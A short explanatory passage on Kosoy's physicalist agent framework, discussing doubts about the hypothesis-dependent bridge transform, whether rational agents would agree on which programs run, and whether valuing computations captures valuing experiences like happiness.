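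One doubt about the physical half is that the bridge transform starts from an agent's hypothesis, so two agents with different hypotheses can disagree about which programs are running. If there is no fact about which agent is right, "running" describes the agent's beliefs as much as the universe. Kosoy and Appel suspected that rational agents would come to agree, since each can recognize that the other's knowledge is part of the physical world, but they left the question open.

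Kosoy's agents also care only about computations, so the support depends on whether everything people value is a computation. If Chalmers is right that a program could conceivably run without any experience, an agent that values happy programs values something other than happiness.

Even if happiness is a computation, someone has to specify which one. Kosoy's agents need a function like h to identify the happy programs, and nobody knows how to write that function either.
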